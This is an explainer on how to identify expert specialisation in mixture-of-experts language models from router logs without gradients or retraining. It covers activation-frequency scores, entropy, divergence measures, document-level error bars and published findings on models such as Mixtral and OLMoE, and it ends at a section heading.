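# Identifying specialisation in mixture-of-experts models without gradients or retraining

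## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what specialisation can mean

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. This takes less computation than running every expert on every token. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024).

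Nobody assigns each expert a subject such as biology or French, although the word "expert" may suggest it. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) stress in *Mixture-of-Experts*, an explainer from the Vector Institute, that any roles the experts have emerge during training and depend on the data, the number of experts and the routing rules. Finding out what an expert does therefore requires examining the trained model. The model chooses experts for every token at every layer, and software can easily log those choices while the model runs. It is harder to infer from those logs what an expert is for.

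### One token, one layer

When a token reaches a layer, the model represents it as a vector, the hidden state h. In Mixtral this vector has 4,096 entries. The router is a matrix W with one row for each expert, and multiplying the two gives one score per expert:

z = Wh

The score z_i is the dot product of h with row i, so it is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that row. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and the others do not run at all for this token. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns scores into positive gate weights g. Each chosen expert E_i processes h, and the layer's output is the weighted sum over the chosen experts:

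y = Σ g_i E_i(h)

The model then adds y to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which every layer adds its output.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, the layer first rescales the incoming vector to a standard size, then scores it against 32 experts, adds a constant to each score, and picks the top four, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026). Each of the model's 24 layers does this separately. Expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, so identifying an expert requires both its layer and its index.

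### Two ways of computing the gate weights

Some designs apply the softmax to every expert's score, and others apply it only to the k chosen scores. In a layer with four experts, k = 2, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a softmax over all four gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer keeps only the first two, so the gate weights in use sum to 0.88. A softmax over the two chosen scores alone gives 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one.

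OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the first convention (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., *OLMoE*, 2024), and Mixtral follows the second. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) applies a softmax over all experts and then divides by the chosen experts' total, which gives the same weights as Mixtral's method (0.64 divided by 0.88 is 0.73). Some models instead use a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats rescaling as optional with a sigmoid too.

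Softmax preserves order, so the same k experts run whether they are chosen before or after it is applied. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) makes this point in a footnote. The order of these steps therefore doesn't affect a count of how often each expert is selected.

Raw gate weights are not comparable between models that follow different conventions. Suppose a router gives 64 experts almost equal scores and picks eight. Under the first convention, the eight gate weights sum to little more than 8/64, or 0.125, and the layer's output shrinks accordingly. ElKady and colleagues give this as the reason for rescaling. Under the second convention, the weights sum to one however close the scores were. A gate weight of 0.5 then shows that an expert scored well relative to the other chosen experts, but not whether it received a large share of the weight across all 64.

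### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models, notably DeepSeek's, also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Designers hope these will absorb common knowledge and leave the routed experts free for narrower work. The evidence for this is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that activates four of 32 routed experts with one that activates three of 31 plus a shared expert, and the second did slightly worse. They suspect this is because it is less flexible, since the number of possible expert combinations falls from 35,960 to 4,495. A shared expert's activation frequency (the share of tokens for which an expert runs) is always 100%, so routing logs contain no information about it.

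Routed experts have the opposite problem, because a router without any constraint tends to favour a few of them. Those few get more training, improve, and attract still more tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with no correction and watched this happen: in the first layer every token initially went to a single expert, a second expert later took some of them, and the rest stayed close to idle. The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

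load-balancing loss = N Σ f_i P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. The sum is large when the same few experts have high values of both f_i and P_i, so training spreads the tokens across the experts. OLMoE multiplies this term by 0.01 before adding it to the ordinary prediction loss.

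This balancing pushes every expert's overall activation frequency towards the same value, k/N. How often each expert runs across all text therefore mostly reflects how well the balancing worked. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes balance as a property of the marginal distribution over experts, and specialisation as a property of the joint distribution of experts and inputs. A router that picked experts at random would be perfectly balanced but have no specialisation. A router that sent French to half of the experts and English to the other half would specialise by language and be just as balanced on an even mix of the two.

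How much experts specialise depends on the batch over which the balancing loss is computed. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, note that most training software computes it within a micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one processor handles at a time. If those sequences are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all experts. When they trained models with micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. When they balanced over the global batch instead, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics, and the models also predicted text better. A failure to find topic specialists in one model may therefore reflect how that model was trained more than how mixture-of-experts models behave in general.

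### The models that researchers study

Much of the research uses four models whose weights anyone can download. The figures for Mixtral and OLMoE come from their developers' reports. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 27 layers, the first with an ordinary feed-forward network. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the layout of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was trained with global-batch balancing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the parameter counts of that model's base version.

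| Model | Expert layers | Routed experts per layer (N) | Chosen per token (k) | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts in total | k/N | Parameters, total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 256 | 25% | 47B / 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1,024 | 12.5% | 6.9B / 1.3B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1,664 | 9.4% | 15.7B / 2.4B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6,144 | 6.25% | 30.5B / 3.3B |

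The k/N column gives the activation frequency each expert would have under even routing, which is the baseline for interpreting any raw percentage. An expert that runs on 20% of mathematics tokens is below the even share in Mixtral but at more than three times that share in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What an expert receives, what it writes, and what is lost without it

Researchers use "specialised" for at least three different properties, and a good deal of the disagreement in this field comes from sliding between them.

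An expert shows routing specialisation when it receives a different mix of tokens than the other experts in its layer do. *MoE Lens* (2026) defines specialisation entirely this way. An expert specialises in a domain if the router sends it significantly more of that domain's tokens than even routing would. If the router chooses six of 64 experts for each token, even routing would send each expert about 9.4% of the tokens.

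An expert is functionally specialised when the output it writes into the residual stream pushes the model towards a distinctive set of next tokens. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) explicitly distinguish between input and output. Because a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero, they measure its contribution to a token as its gate weight times the length of its output vector. One of their examples is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which is active inside LaTeX formatting and strongly promotes closing braces.

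An expert's causal importance is how much the model's loss or behaviour changes when the expert is removed or altered. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from routing. They use "domain experts" for the experts that the router picks often and confidently for a domain. To find "driver experts", they perturb the router's scores and measure how much the model's predictions change. The two sets can overlap but need not be the same.

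An invented example shows how far the properties can come apart. Take a layer with eight experts and k = 2, running on text that is half French and half English, and suppose the model's loss is 2.00 with everything in place. Three of the eight look like this:

| Expert | Share of French tokens received | Share of English tokens received | What its output promotes | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
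| A | 48% | 2% | Nothing; the vector is close to zero | 2.00 |
| B | 25% | 25% | Closing brackets | 2.01 |
| C | 25% | 25% | No distinctive set of tokens | 4.10 |

Experts A, B and C each have an overall activation frequency of 25%, so the layer looks balanced. Expert A specialises in French by its input but does nothing with that input. Expert B has a clear function, but removing it hardly changes the loss because the next expert in the router's ranking has learned nearly the same function and takes over. Expert C has no topic and no recognisable output, but the model stops working without it.

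B also shows that routing specialisation depends on how researchers sort the tokens. B receives an even mix of languages, but it may turn out to be highly selective if they sort the tokens by whether a bracket is open. A finding of "no specialisation" therefore applies only to the labels that the researchers tried.

Experts B and C have counterparts in real models. B resembles the "task experts" described by Herbst and colleagues, which consistently promote specific tokens but may receive tokens from any subject area, giving them a low routing score. C resembles three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed those three in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing randomly chosen experts instead left it at 8.71. The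 same three experts stood out whichever dataset the researchers used to look for them, so they have a large causal effect without belonging to any topic. Expert A remains more of a logical possibility than an observed case, but it is the one that a study using only routing logs would be most likely to get wrong.

### Two restrictions: no gradients and no retraining

A forward pass runs the model on some text. The hidden states pass through the layers, the routers choose experts, and the model outputs predictions for the next tokens. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the actual next tokens. A backward pass then works back through the layers from the loss to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how a very small change in that weight would affect the loss. Training repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and a weight update.

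A frozen model, in the strict sense, is a trained model whose weights do not change during the analysis. It still has gradients, because computing them is a separate step from updating the weights. For example, one can use a backward pass to compute how sensitive the loss is to an expert's row of router weights, without retraining the model.

Counting router choices and ablation both work without gradients or retraining. Ablation means leaving out an expert's contribution during a forward pass and measuring what happens. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimates how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributes to arithmetic, language identification and recalling capital cities. It uses a game-theoretic method that disables experts in many combinations, with no fine-tuning beforehand. Ablation changes the computation, sometimes drastically, but leaves the stored weights intact.

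Computing gradients requires a backward pass, which needs the intermediate results of the forward pass kept in memory. This takes a lot of memory for a large model, and much of the software that serves models to users cannot run a backward pass. The main reason to avoid retraining is that it produces a different model, in which an expert may not have the same role as before.

Papers often use "frozen" to describe only part of a model. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues keep the experts frozen and fine-tune the router. Li and colleagues freeze a pretrained model and train new expert modules and a router on top of it. Both designs are legitimate, but the routing they study is partly a result of the experiment.

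## Turning router choices into a specialisation score

The log of a frozen model's router choices is a long list of expert indices. To turn it into a claim about one expert, researchers compare how often the router picks that expert on different kinds of text. Papers differ in the details, but the usual procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose contrasting inputs: a target set, such as maths problems, and a reference set, such as general text.
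2. Run the model on both sets and record which k experts the router chooses, for every token at every layer.
3. Count the tokens that each expert receives, separately for each document.
4. Divide by the number of tokens to get each expert's activation frequency on each set.
5. Subtract a base rate, usually the expert's frequency on the reference set.
6. Set a threshold and treat the experts above it as candidate specialists.
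7. Repeat the count on fresh inputs and keep only the experts that pass again.

Hooks, small functions that run whenever a given component of the model runs, can log the routers' choices. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, attached hooks to every router in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 40 layers of 256 experts, of which eight per layer process each token. They recorded the choices on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. If routing were even, each expert would receive about 15,700 tokens from each set.

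Collecting the counts takes one forward pass over the inputs. *MoRE* (2026), for example, passes the full training set once through each saved model. All the experts have to fit in memory, which *MC#* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) puts at nearly 90 GB for Mixtral. The counts take little space. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they come to 6,144 numbers per document, while the raw log holds 384 expert indices for every token.

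### Activation frequency and the difference score

Let n_i(D) be the number of tokens in input set D for which expert i is among the k chosen, and T(D) the total number of tokens in D. The activation frequency and the difference score are then

f_i(D) = n_i(D) / T(D)

Δ_i = f_i(target) − f_i(reference)

Muennighoff and colleagues call f_i(D) the "domain specialization" of an expert and compare it with the even share, k/N. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, use a reference set instead. Theirs is the English part of FLORES-200, a collection of texts on many topics with translations into many languages. Their target sets are school maths problems, medical instructions, and FLORES in other languages. They calculate the frequency within each sequence first and then average over sequences:

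Δ_i = mean over target sequences of (a_i / L) − mean over reference sequences of (a_i / L)

Here a_i is the number of tokens that expert i receives from a sequence of length L. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Most experts scored around zero or just below it, and a small percentage had strongly positive scores. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the method identifies specialists and that FLORES is generic enough to serve as a baseline. Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, though. Every token gets exactly k experts, so the frequencies in a layer add up to k and the differences between the two sets add up to zero. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25% of tokens, so its frequency can fall by at most 0.06 but rise by up to 0.94. A few large positive scores will therefore tend to come with many small negative ones, whichever two sets are compared.

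A fixed threshold has a similar problem, because the even share differs between models. One threshold that Bandarkar and colleagues use is a gain of 0.3. To reach it from the even share, an expert would need nearly six times its usual load in Qwen3-30B-A3B but little more than double in Mixtral. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) instead selects the top-scoring experts, and the researcher chooses how many. That makes models easier to compare, but the method always labels the requested number of experts "domain-specific", even if the router chooses at random.

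### Preference for a domain is not devotion to it

Suppose a layer has eight experts and top-2 routing, and the router chooses one of the experts for 4,000 of 10,000 maths tokens and 2,500 of 10,000 general tokens. The expert's frequencies are 0.40 and 0.25, so its difference score is 0.15. It runs 1.6 times as often on maths as on general text, so it seems reasonable to call it a maths expert.

Suppose that maths makes up 5% of the text the model handles in practice, and that the general set represents the rest. Out of every 10,000 tokens, 500 are maths, and the expert receives 200 of those and 2,375 of the other 9,500. Only about 8% of the tokens it receives are maths, so the label "maths expert" would be wrong for the other 92%.

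The calculation is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of maths in real traffic,

share of the expert's tokens that are maths = π f(maths) / [π f(maths) + (1 − π) f(general)]

The share of an expert's tokens that are maths depends on the ratio between how often the expert is selected for maths tokens and for other tokens, and the difference score discards that ratio. An expert with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.01 has a difference of 0.29, and so does one with 0.69 and 0.40. If 5% of all tokens are maths, maths makes up 61% of the first expert's tokens and 8% of the second's. It therefore seems worth reporting both frequencies rather than only the difference.

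The same caution applies to single words. Muennighoff and colleagues define vocabulary specialisation as the share of a token's occurrences that go to a given expert. A value of 100% for "Thursday" means every "Thursday" goes to that expert, but "Thursday" could still be a tiny part of what the expert receives. Rare tokens also reach 100% easily by chance, which is presumably why the published lists leave out tokens with fewer than ten occurrences.

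One attempt to bring the expert's own token mix into the score is in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* It divides a domain's tokens into domain-specific ones and common ones, and calculates

g_i = f_i(D) × (share of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific − share that are common)

If 3,000 of the 4,000 maths tokens in the example are domain-specific, the score is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20. This formula gives lower scores to experts that run often but only on words like "the". However, it doesn't adjust for how common domain-specific tokens are in the maths set. If they make up three quarters of the set, an expert that runs equally often but has no preference between the two kinds of token would also score 0.20.

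### What gate weights add

A count treats an expert with a gate weight of 0.9 the same as one with a gate weight of 0.05. The obvious remedy is to average the gate weights. Huang and colleagues, who want to know which experts they can store at lower precision, compute both quantities over a calibration set of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each:

frequency φ_i = n_i / T  and  mean gate weight w_i = (sum of expert i's gate weights) / T

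The router's weights for an expert don't always match how often it selects that expert. One expert in an early layer of Mixtral has relatively low weights but a notably high selection frequency. The score is the product of weight and frequency, each raised to a tuned power.

w_i is averaged over all tokens, so it mixes how often an expert runs with how much weight it gets when it does. An expert with a weight of 0.5 on 40% of tokens and one with a weight of 0.25 on 80% both have a mean of 0.20. Dividing by n_i instead separates the two, but the average is then noisy for experts that rarely run.

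It also matters whether the hook records the weights before or after rescaling. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Chen and Yao found that the eight chosen experts together receive only 0.182 of the softmax probability on Wikipedia text and 0.170 on code. A researcher who logs the probabilities before rescaling would therefore see the chosen experts' average weight fall by about 7% from Wikipedia to code, although the weights the model uses sum to one in both cases.

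An average over the full softmax is further from what the model does, since it includes experts that never ran. In Chen and Yao's model, those experts hold about 82% of the probability. Bandarkar and colleagues use this average to compare whole routing distributions between languages, because counts gave them sharper distributions with higher variance. They switch to counts to identify individual experts, because counts single out the responsible experts better. This division is sensible, but it means two numbers in the same paper can measure somewhat different things.

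Hu and colleagues combine frequency with the router's certainty. Their certainty-weighted activation score is

S_i(D) = (1 − H_i(D)) × f_i(D),  where H_i(D) is the average of −g log g

and g is the expert's gate weight among the chosen k. The aim is to favour experts that the router picks both often and confidently. The entropy term does this only partly. With natural logarithms, −g log g is 0.09 for a gate weight of 0.9, rises to 0.37 for a gate weight of 0.37, and falls back to 0.08 for a gate weight of 0.02. An expert that the router barely uses thus gets a slightly smaller penalty than one that dominates the output. The score for a single domain also has no base rate in it, so an expert that runs constantly on everything scores well everywhere.

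### Entropy and the effective number of experts

Entropy summarises a whole layer instead of one expert. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) first divides the counts by k times the number of tokens, so that the shares in a layer add up to one:

p_i = n_i / (kT)  and  H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H reaches its maximum, log N, when all N experts are selected equally often. Dividing H by log N gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. If H uses natural logarithms, e^H gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of equally used experts that would have the same entropy. With top-k counts, this number can't fall below k, because no expert can receive more than 1/k of the selections.

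Entropy is not very sensitive to a preference like the one in the maths example. The router selects two experts per token, so the maths expert's share of all selections there is 0.20. If the other seven experts divide the rest evenly, the effective number of experts is 7.8, compared with 8 for perfectly even routing.

Entropy also doesn't show which experts the router chose. Chen and Yao measured similar normalised entropies on Wikipedia text (0.889) and code (0.915), but the 64 busiest experts per layer on Wikipedia and the 64 busiest on code overlapped by 16%, less than the 25% expected of two random sets of 64. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures routing specialisation as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shares from a uniform distribution. This equals log N − H, so it has the same limitation, and a handful of experts that are busy on all text will raise the score in every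 domain.

Results also depend on whether one averages before or after exponentiating the entropy. Suppose one input sends all its weight to a single expert, and another spreads its weight evenly over eight. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) averages the effective number of experts per input, which gives (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. Averaging the two entropies first and then exponentiating gives 2.8. By Jensen's inequality, the second figure never exceeds the first, and the gap grows as the inputs differ more.

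*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) reports a "local" usage, averaged over inputs, and a "global" usage, calculated from weights pooled across all inputs. Global usage measures only load balance, because it is 100% both when eight inputs each send all their weight to a different expert and when every input spreads its weight evenly. Local usage is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

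The gap between pooled entropy and entropy within each category is the mutual information between experts and categories:

MI = H(all categories pooled) − average H within a category

Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, apply this measure to a small English–German model that they trained, with eight experts per layer and three categories of token: lexical, grammatical and syntactic. Mutual information, calculated from the full softmax rather than the chosen experts, peaked at 0.115 in layer 5. When they shuffled the category labels between sentences 1,000 times, the average was 0.0003, so the association is not due to chance. But an untrained router scored 0.027, about a quarter of the trained value, and would almost certainly have passed the shuffling test too. It is still a linear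 map, so it sends different vectors to different experts without having learned anything about grammar.

### Which experts run together

Frequencies contain no information about pairs. Two experts that each run on 25% of tokens may always run together or never do. Muennighoff and colleagues define co-activation as

C(i, j) = n_ij / n_i

where n_ij is the number of tokens for which the router chooses both. It isn't symmetric. If expert A runs on 2,000 tokens, expert B on 5,000, and both on 1,600, then B is present for 80% of A's tokens while A is present for only 32% of B's. For two unrelated, equally busy experts the chance level is (k − 1)/(N − 1), or 11% in OLMoE.

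Co-activation is useful mainly as a warning. When the router almost always selects two experts together, counts can't show which one is responsible for what the model does on those tokens. Co-activation ignores the content of the text, so we have to interpret it alongside the frequencies.

None of the scores so far reflects token order. Wang and colleagues capture some of it with an n-gram measure, the share of windows of n consecutive tokens in which at least one expert is selected for every token. This measure also needs a base rate, because in a layer with eight experts and top-2 routing, two tokens routed independently at random share at least one expert 46% of the time.

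### Divergence from the layer's token mix

Another approach starts from what an expert receives and asks how unusual that mix of tokens is. Herbst and colleagues sort the vocabulary into clusters of tokens that have similar vectors in the model's output matrix, the one that turns a final hidden state into predictions. They vary the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000, so that the categories range from broad kinds of token to narrow themes such as bees and honey. P_i(c) is the share of expert i's tokens that fall in cluster c, and Q(c) is the average of P_j(c) over all the experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

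JSD(P_i, Q) = ½ KL(P_i ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),  with M = ½ (P_i + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(c) log₂ [P(c) / M(c)]

The score is 0 if the expert's token mix matches the layer's and 1 if the two have no tokens in common. Herbst and colleagues apply the same formula to the tokens an expert promotes, which belongs with the analysis of expert outputs.

A preference that looks substantial as a difference score can have a divergence close to zero. The expert in the maths example received 4,000 maths tokens and 2,500 general ones, a mix of 62% to 38%, but its divergence from a layer mix of 50% to 50% is only about 0.01. The divergence also doesn't show the direction of a preference, so an expert that receives a smaller share of maths than the layer mix can score the same as one that receives a larger share. It doesn't measure volume either, so an expert that runs on 1% of tokens can score as high as one that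 runs on 40%.

Q gives every expert equal weight, however many tokens it processed. In a layer with two experts, the first might receive 9,000 tokens, 10% of them maths, and the second 1,000 tokens, 90% of them maths. The text as a whole is then 18% maths, but Q is 50% maths. Both experts are equally far from Q, but the first is much closer than the second to the text as a whole. Both baselines are valid, and "the layer's average" could mean either.

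Small samples also inflate the divergence, because a short random draw never matches the mix it came from exactly. Herbst and colleagues correct for this with a simulated random expert. If a real expert received n tokens, they draw n tokens at random from Q, compute the divergence, take its expected value over such draws, and subtract it from the real expert's score. For K clusters and large n, this correction is approximately

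(K − 1) / (8 n ln 2)

Under even routing, each OLMoE expert receives about 125,000 of their million tokens. At that count, the correction is around 0.00001 with 10 clusters and 0.007 with 5,000. It matters mostly for fine-grained clusters and rarely used experts, where people would otherwise be most tempted to claim a very narrow specialist.

### Choices that change the score

The maths expert's count of 4,000 tokens could have come about in several ways, and some of them have little to do with maths.

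The first possibility is one long document. Suppose the 10,000 maths tokens consist of a single 5,000-token document, on which the expert's frequency is 0.60, and fifty 100-token documents, on which it is 0.20. Averaging by token gives 0.40. Averaging by document, as Bandarkar and colleagues do, gives 0.21, which is below the general frequency of 0.25, so the difference score changes from positive to negative. The token average describes the total workload, while the document average describes a typical document, which is usually closer to what people mean by a domain preference. However, averaging by document gives very short documents as much weight as long ones.

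The chat template could also be responsible. Chat models wrap each message in fixed marker tokens that show who is speaking. If 2,000 of the maths tokens are markers and all of them go to this expert, a frequency of 0.25 on the other 8,000 is enough to bring the total to 4,000. The expert's frequency on actual maths would then match its frequency on general text. Both sets should use the same template, or the count should skip the markers.

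Task format has a similar effect. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the most important neurons inside the experts of six models. When two samples had the same content and format, their sets of important neurons overlapped by 61% to 67% on average. When the content was the same but one sample was multiple-choice and the other was free generation, the overlap was 35%. The study measured neurons rather than router choices, but a neuron's importance depends partly on routing, so the result suggests that comparing maths exam questions with ordinary prose would mix up the effects of subject and format. Bandarkar and colleagues' comparison of maths problems with FLORES is open to this objection.

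Studies also differ in whose text they count. Bandarkar and colleagues run the model on existing text. Wang and colleagues log the tokens that the model generates, up to 1,024 per answer. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) has models write solutions to hard maths problems, keeps the correct ones, and analyses only the response tokens. Generated text is closer to how people use the model, but each model then gets different inputs, so a difference between two models may reflect what they wrote. A limit of 1,024 tokens might also capture a short answer in full but only the opening of a long chain of reasoning. One way to separate the effect of the text from that of the router is to feed the same saved answers through both models.

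Some analyses of hidden states use only the last token of a text, on the assumption that it summarises the preceding tokens. Bandarkar and colleagues considered but rejected this approach for routing, because routing varies more from token to token than hidden states do, depending on part of speech, token type and position. Using one token per text also discards nearly all the data. In a templated prompt, the last token is typically the same marker across texts, so the result would describe how the model routes that marker in different contexts.

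Finally, the score depends on which base rate is subtracted from the expert's frequency. Suppose that frequency is 0.40 on maths, 0.36 on code, 0.20 on chat and 0.14 on legal text. The expert's maths score is 0.15 if we subtract the even share of 0.25, 0.04 if we subtract its frequency on code, and 0.26 if we subtract its frequency on legal text. Zhou and colleagues subtract the average over all the other groups of text, which is less arbitrary than choosing one. However, their nine groups include the same subject in two formats, so the base rate for maths in free generation includes multiple-choice maths. This tends to lower the score of a real maths expert. Subtracting the even share requires no second set of inputs, but it can't distinguish an expert the router chooses mainly for maths from one it chooses often for all kinds of text.

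### Error bars from documents, not tokens

If each of the 10,000 tokens in each set were an independent draw, the difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of 0.0065 and a 95% interval from 0.137 to 0.163.

The tokens are not independent. A proof about triangles will repeat "angle" dozens of times, in similar contexts, and the router will tend to make the same choice each time. The fiftieth "angle" adds little to what the first few showed. If documents have m tokens each, and ρ is the correlation between the router's choices for two tokens from the same document, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

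1 + (m − 1) ρ

Suppose each set consists of 20 documents of 500 tokens and ρ is 0.1. The factor is then 51, so the 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the 95% interval becomes 0.06 to 0.24. With 200 documents of 50 tokens and the same ρ, the interval would be 0.12 to 0.18. For the same amount of compute, many short documents give a narrower interval than a few long ones.

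Bootstrapping whole documents gives an error bar without having to estimate ρ. Each repeat draws 20 documents at random from the 20 maths documents, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the general documents, then recalculates the difference score. The middle 95% of the scores from a thousand repeats is the error bar. The model doesn't have to run again if the log kept separate counts for each document.

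Model evaluation has the same difficulty when several test questions are about one passage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) discusses clustered standard errors, the usual adjustment for this, and warns against relying on large-sample formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. For routing, the relevant sample size is the number of documents. With only twenty, the bootstrap interval won't be very reliable either, though it will be far more accurate than the interval based on tokens.

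Both noise controls described earlier have this weakness. Herbst and colleagues' random expert draws its tokens independently, so the correction is probably too small, especially for experts that receive most of their tokens from a few documents. Chen and Yao estimated the noise in their comparison of Wikipedia and code in a similar way and got 0.00003, against an observed divergence of 0.258 (in natural-log units). The weakness hardly matters there, because the difference between the two kinds of text would still be clear even if the real noise were a hundred times larger.

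Testing many experts at once also produces false positives. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 300 even if the router had no preferences. Corrections for multiple testing reduce the number of false positives, but the highest scores will still be too high on average, because sampling noise helped put some of those experts at the top.

This is why the procedure ends with fresh inputs. Zhou and colleagues collected 128 documents for each of their nine groups and split them in half. They used the first half to identify experts with an unusual concentration of a domain's neurons, then counted router choices on the second. Across the six models, these experts together received a share of the routing that was 4 to 26 percentage points larger on their own domain than on the others. Each document has to stay within one half, because otherwise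 chance patterns in its tokens can appear in both halves and be mistaken for specialisation.

Retesting on fresh documents from the same source guards only against noise. If the maths set contains only school word problems, an expert that responds to apples and train tickets rather than to maths will pass every time. Detecting this requires a second maths dataset of a different kind.

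## What activation counts have shown in trained models

Some published counts of router choices show almost no difference between topics. At the other extreme, a single expert receives nearly every token from one domain. Part of this variation reflects real differences between models, and much of the rest comes from which tokens the researchers counted and what they compared.

### Topics in Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3

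Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialise by topic in Mixtral by running it on subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. They counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last of the model's 32 layers. In all three, the distributions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar. Only a set of synthetic maths problems had a slightly different distribution, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to the set's artificial, narrow language.

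Routing did show patterns at the level of tokens. All the tokens of a word such as "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the indentation in code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, the router's first choice was the same for two consecutive tokens 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the subset, compared with 12.5% for random routing. This is direct evidence of the correlation that makes token-based error bars too narrow.

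The conclusion about topics is fairly weak, since it comes from comparing bar charts by eye in three layers. But Muennighoff and colleagues later repeated the count on Mixtral and got the same result, with every expert close to the even share of 25% in every domain. They also ran the count on their own model, OLMoE, where one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens in arXiv papers, against an even share of 12.5%. On C4, a broad crawl of web text, OLMoE's experts were much closer to even. Since the method was the same for both models, the difference between them is probably real.

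Token-level results for layer 7 of OLMoE show that expert 3 tends to receive family words such as "brother" and "daughter", and it is one of the three most used experts in that layer on books. Expert 4 tends to receive measurement terms such as "GHz", and it is used heavily on arXiv papers and GitHub code but not on books. Either expert could look like a domain specialist in a count by domain, but a preference for certain words would explain the count just as well. In later layers, routing depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read.

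There are at least three possible reasons why Mixtral's experts specialise so little by domain. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect upcycling, which means building a mixture-of-experts model from an ordinary trained model. If Mixtral was upcycled, its experts all started from the same network in Mistral 7B, which may have limited how far they could diverge. Qiu and colleagues point to balancing the load across experts within each micro-batch, and cite Mixtral as a model with some token-level specialisation but hardly any by domain. Mixtral also has only eight experts per layer, so each one has to handle a wide range of text. Comparing Mixtral with OLMoE can't separate these explanations, because the two models differ in too many ways.

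DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison while developing DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 mostly does without a balancing loss. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that the model instead adds an adjustable bias to the routing, which evens out the load without affecting the training gradient. DeepSeek trained two 16-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they balanced the load, then recorded each expert's load on three domains of the Pile. The experts' loads differed more between domains in the model with the bias than in the one with the usual balancing loss.

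DeepSeek showed this in charts without a summary score, using models much smaller than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. A further experiment suggests that the key factor is the amount of text over which the load has to be even. In models with a billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 when DeepSeek balanced each sequence separately, and 2.253 both with the bias and with a balancing loss over the whole batch. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding about global batches, although DeepSeek compared only prediction quality here, not specialisation.

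### Parts of speech

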